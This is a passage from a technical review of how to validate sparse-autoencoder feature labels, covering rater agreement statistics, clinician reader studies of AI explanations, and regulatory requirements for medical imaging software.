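where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of yeses and noes but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

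Liu and colleagues provide a real case. Two of the paper's authors judged how plausible their agent's account of the link between input and output was for 40 features, without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on 37 of the 40 (92.5%) about whether it was plausible enough to pass, with a kappa of 0.826. The paper doesn't print the full counts, but these would produce both figures:

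| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pass | 26 | 1 |
| Rater 1: fail | 2 | 11 |

Rater 1 passes 27 features and rater 2 passes 28. By chance, they would agree on a share of

p_e = (27 × 28 + 13 × 12) / 40² = 0.57

so κ = (0.925 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.826. With only 40 features, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.64 to 1.

Now suppose that both raters pass 37 features and disagree about the other three, with rater 1 passing one and rater 2 passing the other two. They still agree on 92.5%, but chance agreement rises to 0.9275 and kappa falls to −0.03. The sample has almost no features that either rater would fail, so it can't show whether they would recognise the same bad ones, and the low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that either was careless. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing features with low, middle and high scores. Their sample is good for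 testing agreement, but its pass rate isn't an estimate of the pass rate in an ordinary dictionary.

The two raters agreed less about whether a feature's input and output meanings were the same, different but linked, or unconnected. They gave the same answer for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. Liu and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate on a widely used scale. The earlier figure, that the two meanings differ for 70.7% of features, came from a language model making the same judgment, so it is less certain than it looks. It would be more reliable if most of the disagreements were between "linked" and "unconnected", since both count as different.

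These figures mean little unless the raters work independently. In the vision study with 16 students, the researchers also annotated about 6,600 features and checked each other's work to refine the descriptions. This probably improved the descriptions, but agreement measured afterward would be too high.

### When people and judge models agree

Jin and colleagues checked whether GPT-5-mini, the judge in their test of label quality, agrees with human annotators. Three annotators each studied 30 features, wrote their own labels, and predicted which of 15 new passages would make each feature fire. Each annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. The correlation between the annotators' interpretability scores and GPT-5-mini's was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

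Both results can be true because most of the passages are easy to judge. In an example from the paper, the label describes words for round shapes, and nine of the 15 passages mention nothing round, so almost anyone would answer no to those. Only one passage, about the eleventh round of a competition, tests where the label stops applying.

The features' scores depend on answers to the few hard questions. A 97.3% match between GPT-5-mini and people leaves about 12 differences in 450 answers. Features in these SAEs scored about 0.92 on average, or roughly one error in 15 answers, so their scores are close together. One different answer moves a feature's score by 0.067, which can change its rank. GPT-5-mini may therefore be an adequate substitute for people when estimating a dictionary's average score, but it is less reliable for choosing the dictionary's best features.

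The 97.3% also measures agreement with the judge, not accuracy in predicting when features fire. If a person and a model both label the "don't stop" feature "stop", they will both wrongly predict that it fires on "bus stop", and this will count as agreement. A validation study should therefore report how often each of them predicts the firing correctly, as well as how often they agree. Results from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

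In Liu and colleagues' study, the model's pass decisions matched one rater's on 95% of features and the other's on 92.5%, about as often as the raters matched each other. This supports using the model to judge plausibility, but it doesn't show that the model or the raters could predict what a feature does on new text.

### Five medical experts and thirty features

*Explanations that Transfer*, by Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), is the closest of these studies to clinical use. They work at Doctolib, a health-technology company, on systems that search medical literature by turning questions and passages into vectors. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on these vectors, allowing 64 features to fire on each text. MedGemma, a medical language model, described each feature from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, plus two documents that did not activate it.

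Five medical experts then read the descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage. The feature fired on its passage in 15 cases and did not fire in the other 15. The experts rated whether it would fire from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). Their average ratings had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.92 and correctly predicted the result for 27 of the 30 passages (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%).

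The experts made all three errors on passages where the feature fired but they expected it to be inactive. They correctly identified 12 of the 15 passages where it fired (80%, with an interval of about 55% to 93%) and all 15 where it did not. If their answers show where the described concept is present, the concept was absent from three of the 15 passages where the feature fired. The perfect result on the other 15 passages is less impressive. Bouchacourt and Brison required only that the feature be inactive on them, so many were probably about unrelated medical topics.

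The main limitation is the choice of features. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, out of 2,379 scored on the same collection of texts, so the experts saw only features from the top 2.5%. Across all the scored features, MedGemma's predictions from these descriptions had an average AUC of 0.739. The experts' 0.92 comes from a much higher-scoring set of features, so it doesn't show that people predict better than the model.

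Some of the top 60 features may also have scored highly by chance. Each score was based on at most three firing and three silent texts. Ignoring ties, a useless description would place all three firing texts above all three silent ones 1 time in 20, so 2,379 useless descriptions would produce about 119 perfect scores. The real descriptions were clearly better than useless on average, and the experts' success suggests that many of the selected ones were good. But if the experts judged any of the passages used to compute the high scores, the same chance matches between descriptions and passages would have raised both the scores and the experts' success rate.

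The study included no low-scoring features, so it also can't show whether experts would find their descriptions worse. Researchers need to know this before using the automated score as a filter. The study can't validate any single description either, because it tested each feature on only one passage. For half of the features, that passage was one on which the feature fired, and for the other half it was one on which the feature didn't fire.

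The firings were also relatively strong, because a passage counted as positive only if the feature was among the 20 strongest of the 64 active on it. Even within those 20, MedGemma's average predicted probability of firing fell from 0.449 for the five strongest features to 0.210 for the five weakest. Experts might also have missed more of the weaker firings.

Jin and colleagues did not limit their 30 features to the best-scoring ones, and they asked 15 questions about each. However, their annotators were not experts, and their main result was agreement with a model. A stronger medical study would combine the two designs. It could draw features at random from all 2,379 and give experts several passages for each, including some that don't activate the feature but are hard to distinguish from those that do. The dictionary has separate features for kidney stones and kidney disease, so a passage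 about kidney disease without stones would be a fair test of the kidney stone description. Adding individual dimensions of the original vectors, with descriptions written in the same way, would show how much the SAE had improved on them.

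## Reader studies of decisions made with explanations

A doctor who can predict when a "kidney stones" feature fires may make the same decisions without it. To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Radiology has a standard experiment for this, the multi-reader, multi-case study. Several readers judge the same cases with and without a tool, and researchers compare both sets of judgements with a reference standard independent of the readers and the tool, such as a biopsy.

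Readers may do better the second time only because they remember the case. Researchers therefore leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout period, between the two readings. They can also randomise the order, so that half of the readers start with the tool and half without it, which keeps practice from favouring either condition.

### From ratings to an area

A plain yes or no mixes skill with caution, since a radiologist can find more effusions just by reporting more of everything. Readers therefore usually rate how sure they are that disease is present. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible cutoff on the rating scale. The area under this curve is the AUC, which earlier sections used to score features. With ties counted as half, it is

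AUC = P(Y > X) + ½ P(Y = X)

where Y is the rating of a random case with the disease and X the rating of a random case without it. Suppose a reader rates two X-rays with effusions at 5 and 3, and two without at 3 and 1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

The AUC can rise without any decision changing, for example if a reader lowers a healthy patient's rating from 2 to 1. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers therefore gave both a continuous score and a decision on whether to recall the patient. With AI, the AUC rose modestly and reading time fell, but diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

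### Why more cases can't replace readers

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the usual analysis, which Obuchowski and Rockette introduced. It models the AUC of reader j in condition i as

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is a constant, τᵢ is the effect of the condition, and Rⱼ is the reader's general skill. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ describes how the condition's effect on this reader differs from its average effect. The error εᵢⱼ comes from the choice of cases and from the reader's own inconsistency. Because everyone judges the same cases, the errors are correlated. Cov₁ is their covariance for one reader in two conditions, Cov₂ for two readers in one condition, and Cov₃ for two readers in two conditions. With r readers, the difference between the average AUCs of the two conditions has the variance

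V = (2/r) [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

where σ²_TR is the variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ and σ²_ε that of the errors. Doubling the number of cases halves σ²_ε and the covariances, but leaves σ²_TR unchanged.

Hillis and Schartz illustrate this with a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta, using two kinds of MRI on 114 patients. The estimates were σ²_TR = 0.000200, σ²_ε = 0.000802, Cov₁ = 0.000347, Cov₂ = 0.000344 and Cov₃ = 0.000239. For three readers and 114 cases, they give

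V = (2/3) [0.000200 + 0.000455 + 2 × 0.000105] = 0.000577

and a standard error of √V = 0.024. The same calculation gives the other standard errors:

| Readers | 114 cases | 2,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

With three readers, going from 2,000 cases to an unlimited number barely reduces the standard error, because readers differ in how much they gain. The variance of their true gains is 2σ²_TR, which is a standard deviation of 0.020. Even if the researchers measured three readers' gains perfectly, the average would still have a standard error of 0.020 / √3 = 0.012 as an estimate for radiologists in general. With 114 cases, the standard error can't fall below 0.014, however many readers are added.

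To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, this study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. An analysis that treats the five readers as fixed needs only 126 cases, but its conclusion applies only to those five people. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any wider claim.

### Four arms for a concept explanation

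Suppose the X-ray model from the earlier examples suggests "effusion" and shows the label of feature 2117 as its reason. If radiologists do better with this tool than without it, the improvement may come from the suggestion alone. Testing the effect of the explanation requires a study with four arms. The accuracies below are invented for a set of 100 X-rays, of which the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

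| Arm | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model output | 75% | 60% | 72.0% |
| Output only | 90% | 45% | 81.0% |
| Output with its real explanation | 92% | 55% | 84.6% |
| Output with a plausible but false explanation | 92% | 40% | 81.6% |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- Output only against no output gives the effect of the model's advice, here 9 points.
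- The real explanation against output only gives the effect of adding the explanation, 3.6 points.
- The real explanation against the false one shows whether readers use what the explanation says, since both arms contain an explanation of the same kind. The difference is 3 points.
- The false explanation against output only shows whether people follow advice more readily just because a reason comes with it.

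In this example, when the model is right, either explanation makes readers slightly more willing to accept its advice, and the real one has no advantage over the false one. When the model is wrong, the real explanation helps readers notice the mistake, while the false one makes them more likely to accept it. Without the fourth arm, a study would attribute the whole 3.6 points to the content of the explanation.

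The false explanations in the fourth arm should name concepts that are absent from the image but would fit the suggested diagnosis, with the same wording and stated confidence as the real labels. Readers can see that such a concept is missing, but they couldn't tell that the model hadn't used a concept without an intervention on the model.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar set of conditions. Clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then with the model's dose, and then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the pairing between patient characteristics and their contributions to the dose, and didn't tell the clinicians that these explanations were faulty. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled items matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. This ensured that the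 explanations were wrong, but may also have made them easier to recognise as wrong than a real system's errors.

A reader who spots one false explanation may distrust every later one, so the fourth arm should come last or have its own readers. Using separate readers for each condition requires more people. In a comparison of two conditions by Hillis and Schartz, eight readers who judged 134 cases in both conditions gave the same statistical power as 20 readers, ten per condition, who judged 135 cases each.

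### Measuring over-reliance

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. The most direct measure of over-reliance is participants' accuracy on cases the model gets wrong, so a study has to include enough of them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so a participant who copied every suggestion would have scored perfectly.

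Researchers can also count switches. In a helpful switch, a reader who was wrong alone becomes right after seeing the advice, and in a harmful one the reverse happens. With 12 helpful switches and 3 harmful ones in 100 cases, accuracy rises by 9 points. It rises by the same 9 points with 30 helpful and 21 harmful ones, but the second tool is much riskier if the model ever gets worse. A useful rate is

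harmful switch rate = harmful switches / cases where the reader was right alone and the model was wrong

In the invented example, readers working alone were right on 12 of the 20 cases that the model got wrong. If the advice misled them on 3 of those 12, the rate is 25%.

People also change their minds without advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured this by showing each clinician one image twice. Having a group read the cases twice without the model would better estimate how many changed answers to expect by chance.

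Readers' confidence and the time they take to decide help to interpret these counts. A good explanation should make readers more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong, so a rise in average confidence isn't a benefit in itself. Extra time could mean that readers are checking the explanation or struggling to understand it.

### When the explanation reveals a bad reason

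Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of biased models in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 clinicians took part. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

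The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray. Each clinician judged two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
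| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians could have noticed the fault. Adding the heatmaps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no model at all.

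A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to work out why. A concept label such as "low bone density" could name the reason, which might make it easier to see that the reason is bad, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Concept explanations for melanoma

In 2024, Chanda and colleagues tested a model that explains its diagnoses in words. They trained it to detect signs that dermatologists look for in a mole, such as black dots near its edge, and to diagnose melanoma when it finds at least two signs of the disease. The explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image. Clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw both the diagnosis and the explanation in the third. Of the 116 clinicians who finished, 115 were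 dermatologists, either board-certified or in training.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis clearly helped the clinicians, but the extra gain from the explanation was not significant (P = 0.34). The explanation did raise their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. The rounds ran in a fixed order, so any practice effect would have favoured the explanation.

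Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, which was not significant either. This doesn't show that the explanations are safe, since the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9. To claim that explanations don't increase over-reliance, a developer needs a noninferiority test (Hillis and Schartz), in which the developer sets the largest acceptable increase in advance and the whole interval must lie below it. With a limit of 5 points, these data would fail the test.

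Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, possibly because the explanations use expert vocabulary. But experts also disagree about which diagnostic signs an image shows. When two clinicians explained the same image, the overlap between the signs they chose averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 between clinicians and the model. No test can establish which signs are present in the way a biopsy can establish the diagnosis.

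*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with eye tracking, did find that explanations improved accuracy. The 76 dermatologists, who each assessed 16 images, reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations added (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Their eyes also stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the model, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort.

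The order matters more here because each dermatologist saw their images first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the 2.8 points. The P value comes from a paired t-test on the readers' scores. Hillis and Schartz point out that when all readers judge the same cases, such a test supports conclusions about other readers but not about other cases. To the extent that the dermatologists shared images, the P value therefore understates the uncertainty about new lesions.

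Heatmaps have done no better. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. In this study and the first melanoma study, the model's prediction added 5 to 6 percentage points and the explanation added less than 1. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

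### No trial with SAE features yet

No published trial appears to have tested whether explanations built from SAE features change clinicians' decisions. The medical experts in Bouchacourt and Brison's study predicted when features would fire but made no clinical decisions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a language model to generate descriptions of 100 features for each of two image models, and another model to evaluate them by ranking the true description against four wrong ones.

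SAE features would probably do less well in reader studies than the explanations in the melanoma studies did. In the 2024 model, dermatologists defined the signs, and the model applied a fixed rule to the signs it detected to reach a diagnosis. SAE features aren't guaranteed to match their labels or affect the output, so a reader study would be premature until they have passed tests of label fit and causal use. Without those tests, a poor result could come from bad labels, features that don't matter to the output, or readers who ignore good explanations.

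How easily readers can check a label may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hypothesizes that AI helps most when clinicians can easily verify its output, as when a system marks a spot on a mammogram. If this is right, the label "pleural effusion" with an outlined region would be more useful than an accurate label for a texture that no textbook describes.

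The image retrieval task in the SAE study of medical images would suit a reader study. A language model translates a doctor's written query into features, which are then used to retrieve similar images. For one of the two image models, retrieval with five features per image kept 97.7% of the quality achieved with the full activations. But in one example, that model lacked a clean feature for the abdomen and returned images of the chest. A reader study could measure whether doctors find relevant cases faster, and whether seeing the feature labels helps them notice such mistakes.

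### Enriched cases and laboratory conditions

Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than clinicians see in practice, because a random sample would contain too few. Half of the lesions in the 2024 melanoma study were melanomas, compared with about 22% in the model's training data. Enriching the sample this way makes studies affordable, but it changes predictive values, and readers who expect more disease may report it more often.

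Researchers can enrich a study with model errors as well. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the cases with a model came from a biased one, so the average effect over all cases wouldn't apply to a hospital. Their separate figures allow a rough calculation. If a share q of cases resembles those with the biased model, and the rest resemble those with the standard model, the net effect with heatmaps is

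4.4 (1 − q) − 9.1q

This is positive as long as q is below about 33%, or about 20% without heatmaps. Both limits are uncertain because the underlying estimates are, but they show why a study should report results separately for correct and incorrect output. Each hospital can then weight the results by its own error rate.

Conditions in an experiment also differ from those at work. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students used their own devices and saw images one at a time, without being able to go back. Their accuracy was lower than expected. Readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer, and they may study an explanation that they would skip on a busy day. Some readers may trust a tool more after months of correct advice, which can't be seen in a study of 15 images.

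### When nobody acts on the explanation

*From Algorithm to Bedside* tells clinicians to ask first what decision an AI tool changes. If an explanation changes nobody's decision, a reader study has nothing to measure. When the Google DeepMind team used SAE features to find formatting differences in its training prompts, it could confirm them by looking at the prompts. If a feature triggers an automatic alarm and nobody sees the feature's label, the alarm should be judged by its error rates.

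A reader study is necessary once someone uses the label shown next to an alarm to decide whether to respond. The readers have to be the people who will make that decision, such as radiologists, content moderators or safety auditors.

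## What diagnostic imaging tools must prove, and what carries over

Developers need several kinds of evidence, including reader studies, before they sell software that interprets medical images. Few SAE features will ever guide a patient's care, but medical regulators' requirements are still a useful checklist for feature labels, because regulators have spent years working out how to test whether a program's output means what its maker claims. The checklist has gaps because regulators wrote it for measurements and diagnoses, not for a model's inner workings.

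### Three questions about an output

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. In IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), it sets three questions for the developer of any software with a medical purpose:

1. Valid clinical association: does accepted science or good evidence connect the software's output with the medical condition?
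2. Analytical validation: does the software turn its input into accurate, reliable and precise output?
3. Clinical validation: does using the output achieve the intended purpose, in the intended patients and in the course of ordinary care?

For example, a program might measure the fluid around the lungs to monitor heart failure. To answer the first question, the developer needs evidence that more fluid goes with worse heart failure. To answer the second, the developer must show that the program's volumes match a trusted measurement and that measuring the same patient again gives nearly the same volume. The answer to the third depends on whether doctors who use the volumes treat their patients better.

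Suppose instead that a developer shows doctors a warning whenever feature 2117 fires. The second question then covers label fit and coverage, and the third covers usefulness. The questions cover stability only partly, through precision, and they don't cover causal use, because a warning can be accurate whether or not the model uses the feature.

How much evidence the developer needs depends on the risk. IMDRF sorts software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output matters to the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition falls in the highest category, and software that only informs the treatment of a serious condition falls in the lowest. The same feature could therefore need much more evidence in one product than in another.

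The IMDRF document is not binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as guidance in December 2017, but an FDA list shows it as archived on 6 January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this a withdrawal and dates it to 7 January. The three questions remain the forum's position, and European Commission guidance on clinical evidence for medical software draws on them.

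### Current guidance in the United States and Europe

The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, first issued in 2012, covers software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist. It describes two kinds of test. In standalone testing, the developer runs the software without a radiologist on images not used to develop it, and compares its marks with a reference standard. The developer must first define what counts as a hit, for example by how much a mark must overlap an expert-drawn outline. The results include sensitivity and the number of false marks per image, with confidence intervals. The second test is a reader study, in which radiologists interpret images with and without the software, because they may ignore correct marks or accept false ones.

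The FDA's guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. According to HLC's *AI as health care*, the FDA wants developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for declining performance after release. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that the agency encourages clear labelling of what the AI does and its limits.

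FDA's guidance on updates to AI devices, by contrast, is final. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a device, and how it will test them, before making them.

The FDA is still deciding how to evaluate models that write reports, such as MAIRA-2. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) names two tools that draft chest X-ray reports and received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026. The designation speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering tests modelled on the training of clinicians. A developer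 would first run benchmarks of medical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results under realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomised trial. The discussion paper is not guidance, and the FDA has not committed to this approach.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires clinical evidence for medical software. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk and requires it to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, though these duties do not apply yet. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers human oversight and performance in real use as well as validation.

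STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a checklist of 40 items that researchers should report in a study of an AI diagnostic test, such as where the data came from and how they divided it. It doesn't set a level of performance that the test must reach, so a study can follow the whole checklist and still find that the test is useless.

### Nobody has to validate the explanation

None of these documents appears to require proof that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A regulator could treat the explanation as part of the output and ask whether it is true of the patient. If the tool displays "fluid at the base of the left lung", a radiologist can check the X-ray. But even if the fluid is there, the explanation could be wrong about the model, which might have relied on a chest drain in the image instead.

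US law comes closest in an exemption for software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. But as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption. Even where the exemption applies, the review is meant to let clinicians judge the recommendation, for instance by comparing it with a treatment guideline, and wouldn't show them whether the stated basis produced the recommendation.

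So a developer could satisfy a regulator with a feature label that nobody had tested by ablation. This is defensible for a device that only finds effusions, since patients benefit from correct answers however the device reaches them. The missing test matters more when the explanation is itself the product, or when a doctor uses the explanation to decide whether to trust an answer.

### Measuring the same patient twice

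Precision has two parts in medical imaging. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements of the same patient under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when something changes, such as the scanner, the hospital or the operator.

To measure repeatability, researchers scan each of n patients twice. If dᵢ is the difference between the two results for patient i, the within-subject standard deviation is

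s_w = √(Σ dᵢ² / 2n)

The difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × s_w, and about 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. This gives the repeatability coefficient:

RC = 1.96 × √2 × s_w = 2.77 s_w

Suppose a program measures the fluid around the lungs of five patients, who each have two scans a few minutes apart.

| Patient | First scan (ml) | Second scan (ml) | Difference |
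|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 400 | 390 | −10 |

The squared differences add up to 1,000, so s_w = √(1,000 / 10) = 10 ml and the repeatability coefficient is 28 ml. If a patient's volume rises from 200 to 220 ml in a week, that could easily be measurement error, but a rise to 240 ml probably isn't. Five patients give only a rough estimate of the coefficient, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 68 ml. With 35 patients and the same s_w, the interval would be about 22 to 36 ml.

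If scans at different hospitals add variation with a standard deviation of 15 ml, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 15²) = 18 ml. The equivalent coefficient for reproducibility is 2.77 × 18 = 50 ml, so when a patient switches hospitals, a doctor must see a much larger change to be confident that it is real.

Researchers can apply the same test to an SAE feature without a label. Suppose feature 2117 counts as firing when its value is above 1.0, and its s_w is 0.2. If a patient's long-run average is 1.1, random variation would keep the feature from firing on about 31% of images. At an average of 1.3, the share falls to 7%. An explanation that appears for one X-ray but not for another of the same unchanged patient is of little use to a doctor, even if the label fits whenever the feature fires.

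However, the repeatability coefficient can be misleading for sparse features. Suppose a feature fires on neither image for eight of ten patients, and its value changes by 1.0 between the two images for each of the other two. Over all ten patients, s_w is √(2 / 20) = 0.32 and the coefficient is 0.88. Over the two patients on whom it fires, s_w is √(2 / 4) = 0.71 and the coefficient is 1.96. Including the other eight makes the feature look more than twice as repeatable. A better report would give the coefficient for patients on whom the feature fires at least once, and the share of patients for whom it switches on or off between images.

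Report-writing models need another check because they can give different outputs for the same image. Running the model several times on one X-ray separates this variation from differences between scans.

Retraining the SAE from a new seed might produce different features, but a product would ship with one fixed dictionary, so its users would not notice. Stability across seeds matters when the claim is about the model itself, or when the developer replaces the dictionary.

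### How radiology researchers tested saliency maps

Medical researchers have tested one kind of explanation separately from the diagnosis. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues examined eight saliency methods on models that read chest X-rays. They used two public collections, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia, and asked four things of each method:

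- Does the map highlight the abnormality?
- Does the map change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights?
- Do two separately trained models of the same design produce similar maps?
- Do models of different designs produce similar maps?

All eight methods failed at least one test. In the first test, the researchers scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The maps scored 0.024 to 0.224 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the abnormality. For pneumonia, they scored 0.160 to 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to locate it. Five methods failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images.

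Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). One group of radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality to provide the reference standard, and a separate group did the same task to provide a human benchmark. One measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a map marks 300 pixels, a radiologist marks 200, and 100 pixels are marked by both, the score is 100 / 400 = 0.25. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

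A map can be right about the model and still match radiologists' outlines poorly. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, and a model may learn to recognise the drain instead of the air. A map that highlights the drain would then correctly explain a bad model but score badly against the outlines. A map that always highlighted the air would score well and hide the model's reliance on the drain.

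The randomisation test, the same kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues ran, is better evidence about the explanation itself because it is the only one of the four that isolates how the map depends on what the model learned. Disagreement between two trained models' maps is ambiguous, since the models can rely on different parts of the image. Disagreement between two SAE dictionaries is ambiguous in the same way.

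For feature labels, the precedent suggests testing separately whether a label agrees with experts and whether it depends on the model, and never accepting one result in place of the other. It also supports comparing an explanation with a tool built for the same job. Arun and colleagues recommended using a detection or segmentation network to locate an abnormality. Similarly, a linear probe may be the better choice for detecting a known concept.

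### Which requirements carry over

The table lists nine requirements for diagnostic tools and shows how well each works as a test of a feature label. The last column covers features that respond consistently to something people have no name for.

| Requirement | Verdict | Reason | Feature with no known concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | Carries over | The use determines which errors matter | State what the feature is for, such as predicting an outcome |
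| Independent test data | Carries over | Label writing and feature selection can both overfit | Same requirement |
| Expert reference standard | Carries over with changes | Experts can judge the image but not the model's reasons | Use a later outcome or the model's own behaviour |
| Error rates with intervals | Carries over with changes | They need a firing threshold and fresh data after a search | No sensitivity to a concept; report errors in predicting the outcome |
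| Repeatability | Carries over with changes | Many zero values distort the usual coefficient | Needs no label, so it works equally well |
| Subgroups | Carries over | A specific feature may take over some of a general one's cases | Compare predictions across groups, not just firing rates |
| Reader studies | Carries over with changes | They need an arm with false explanations | Test example images in place of a label |
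| Clinical benefit | Does not carry over | A label can describe a model correctly and help no patient | Needed only if someone claims a benefit |
| Revalidation after changes | Carries over | Updating the model can change when a feature fires | Same requirement, though a changed meaning is harder to notice |

Independence is harder to achieve for a feature than for an ordinary diagnostic tool, because the test images should be new to the model, to the SAE, to whoever wrote the label, and to whoever chose the feature. Images from another hospital are even better. All images of one patient must also stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a feature that recognises the patient's pacemaker could appear to recognise the disease.

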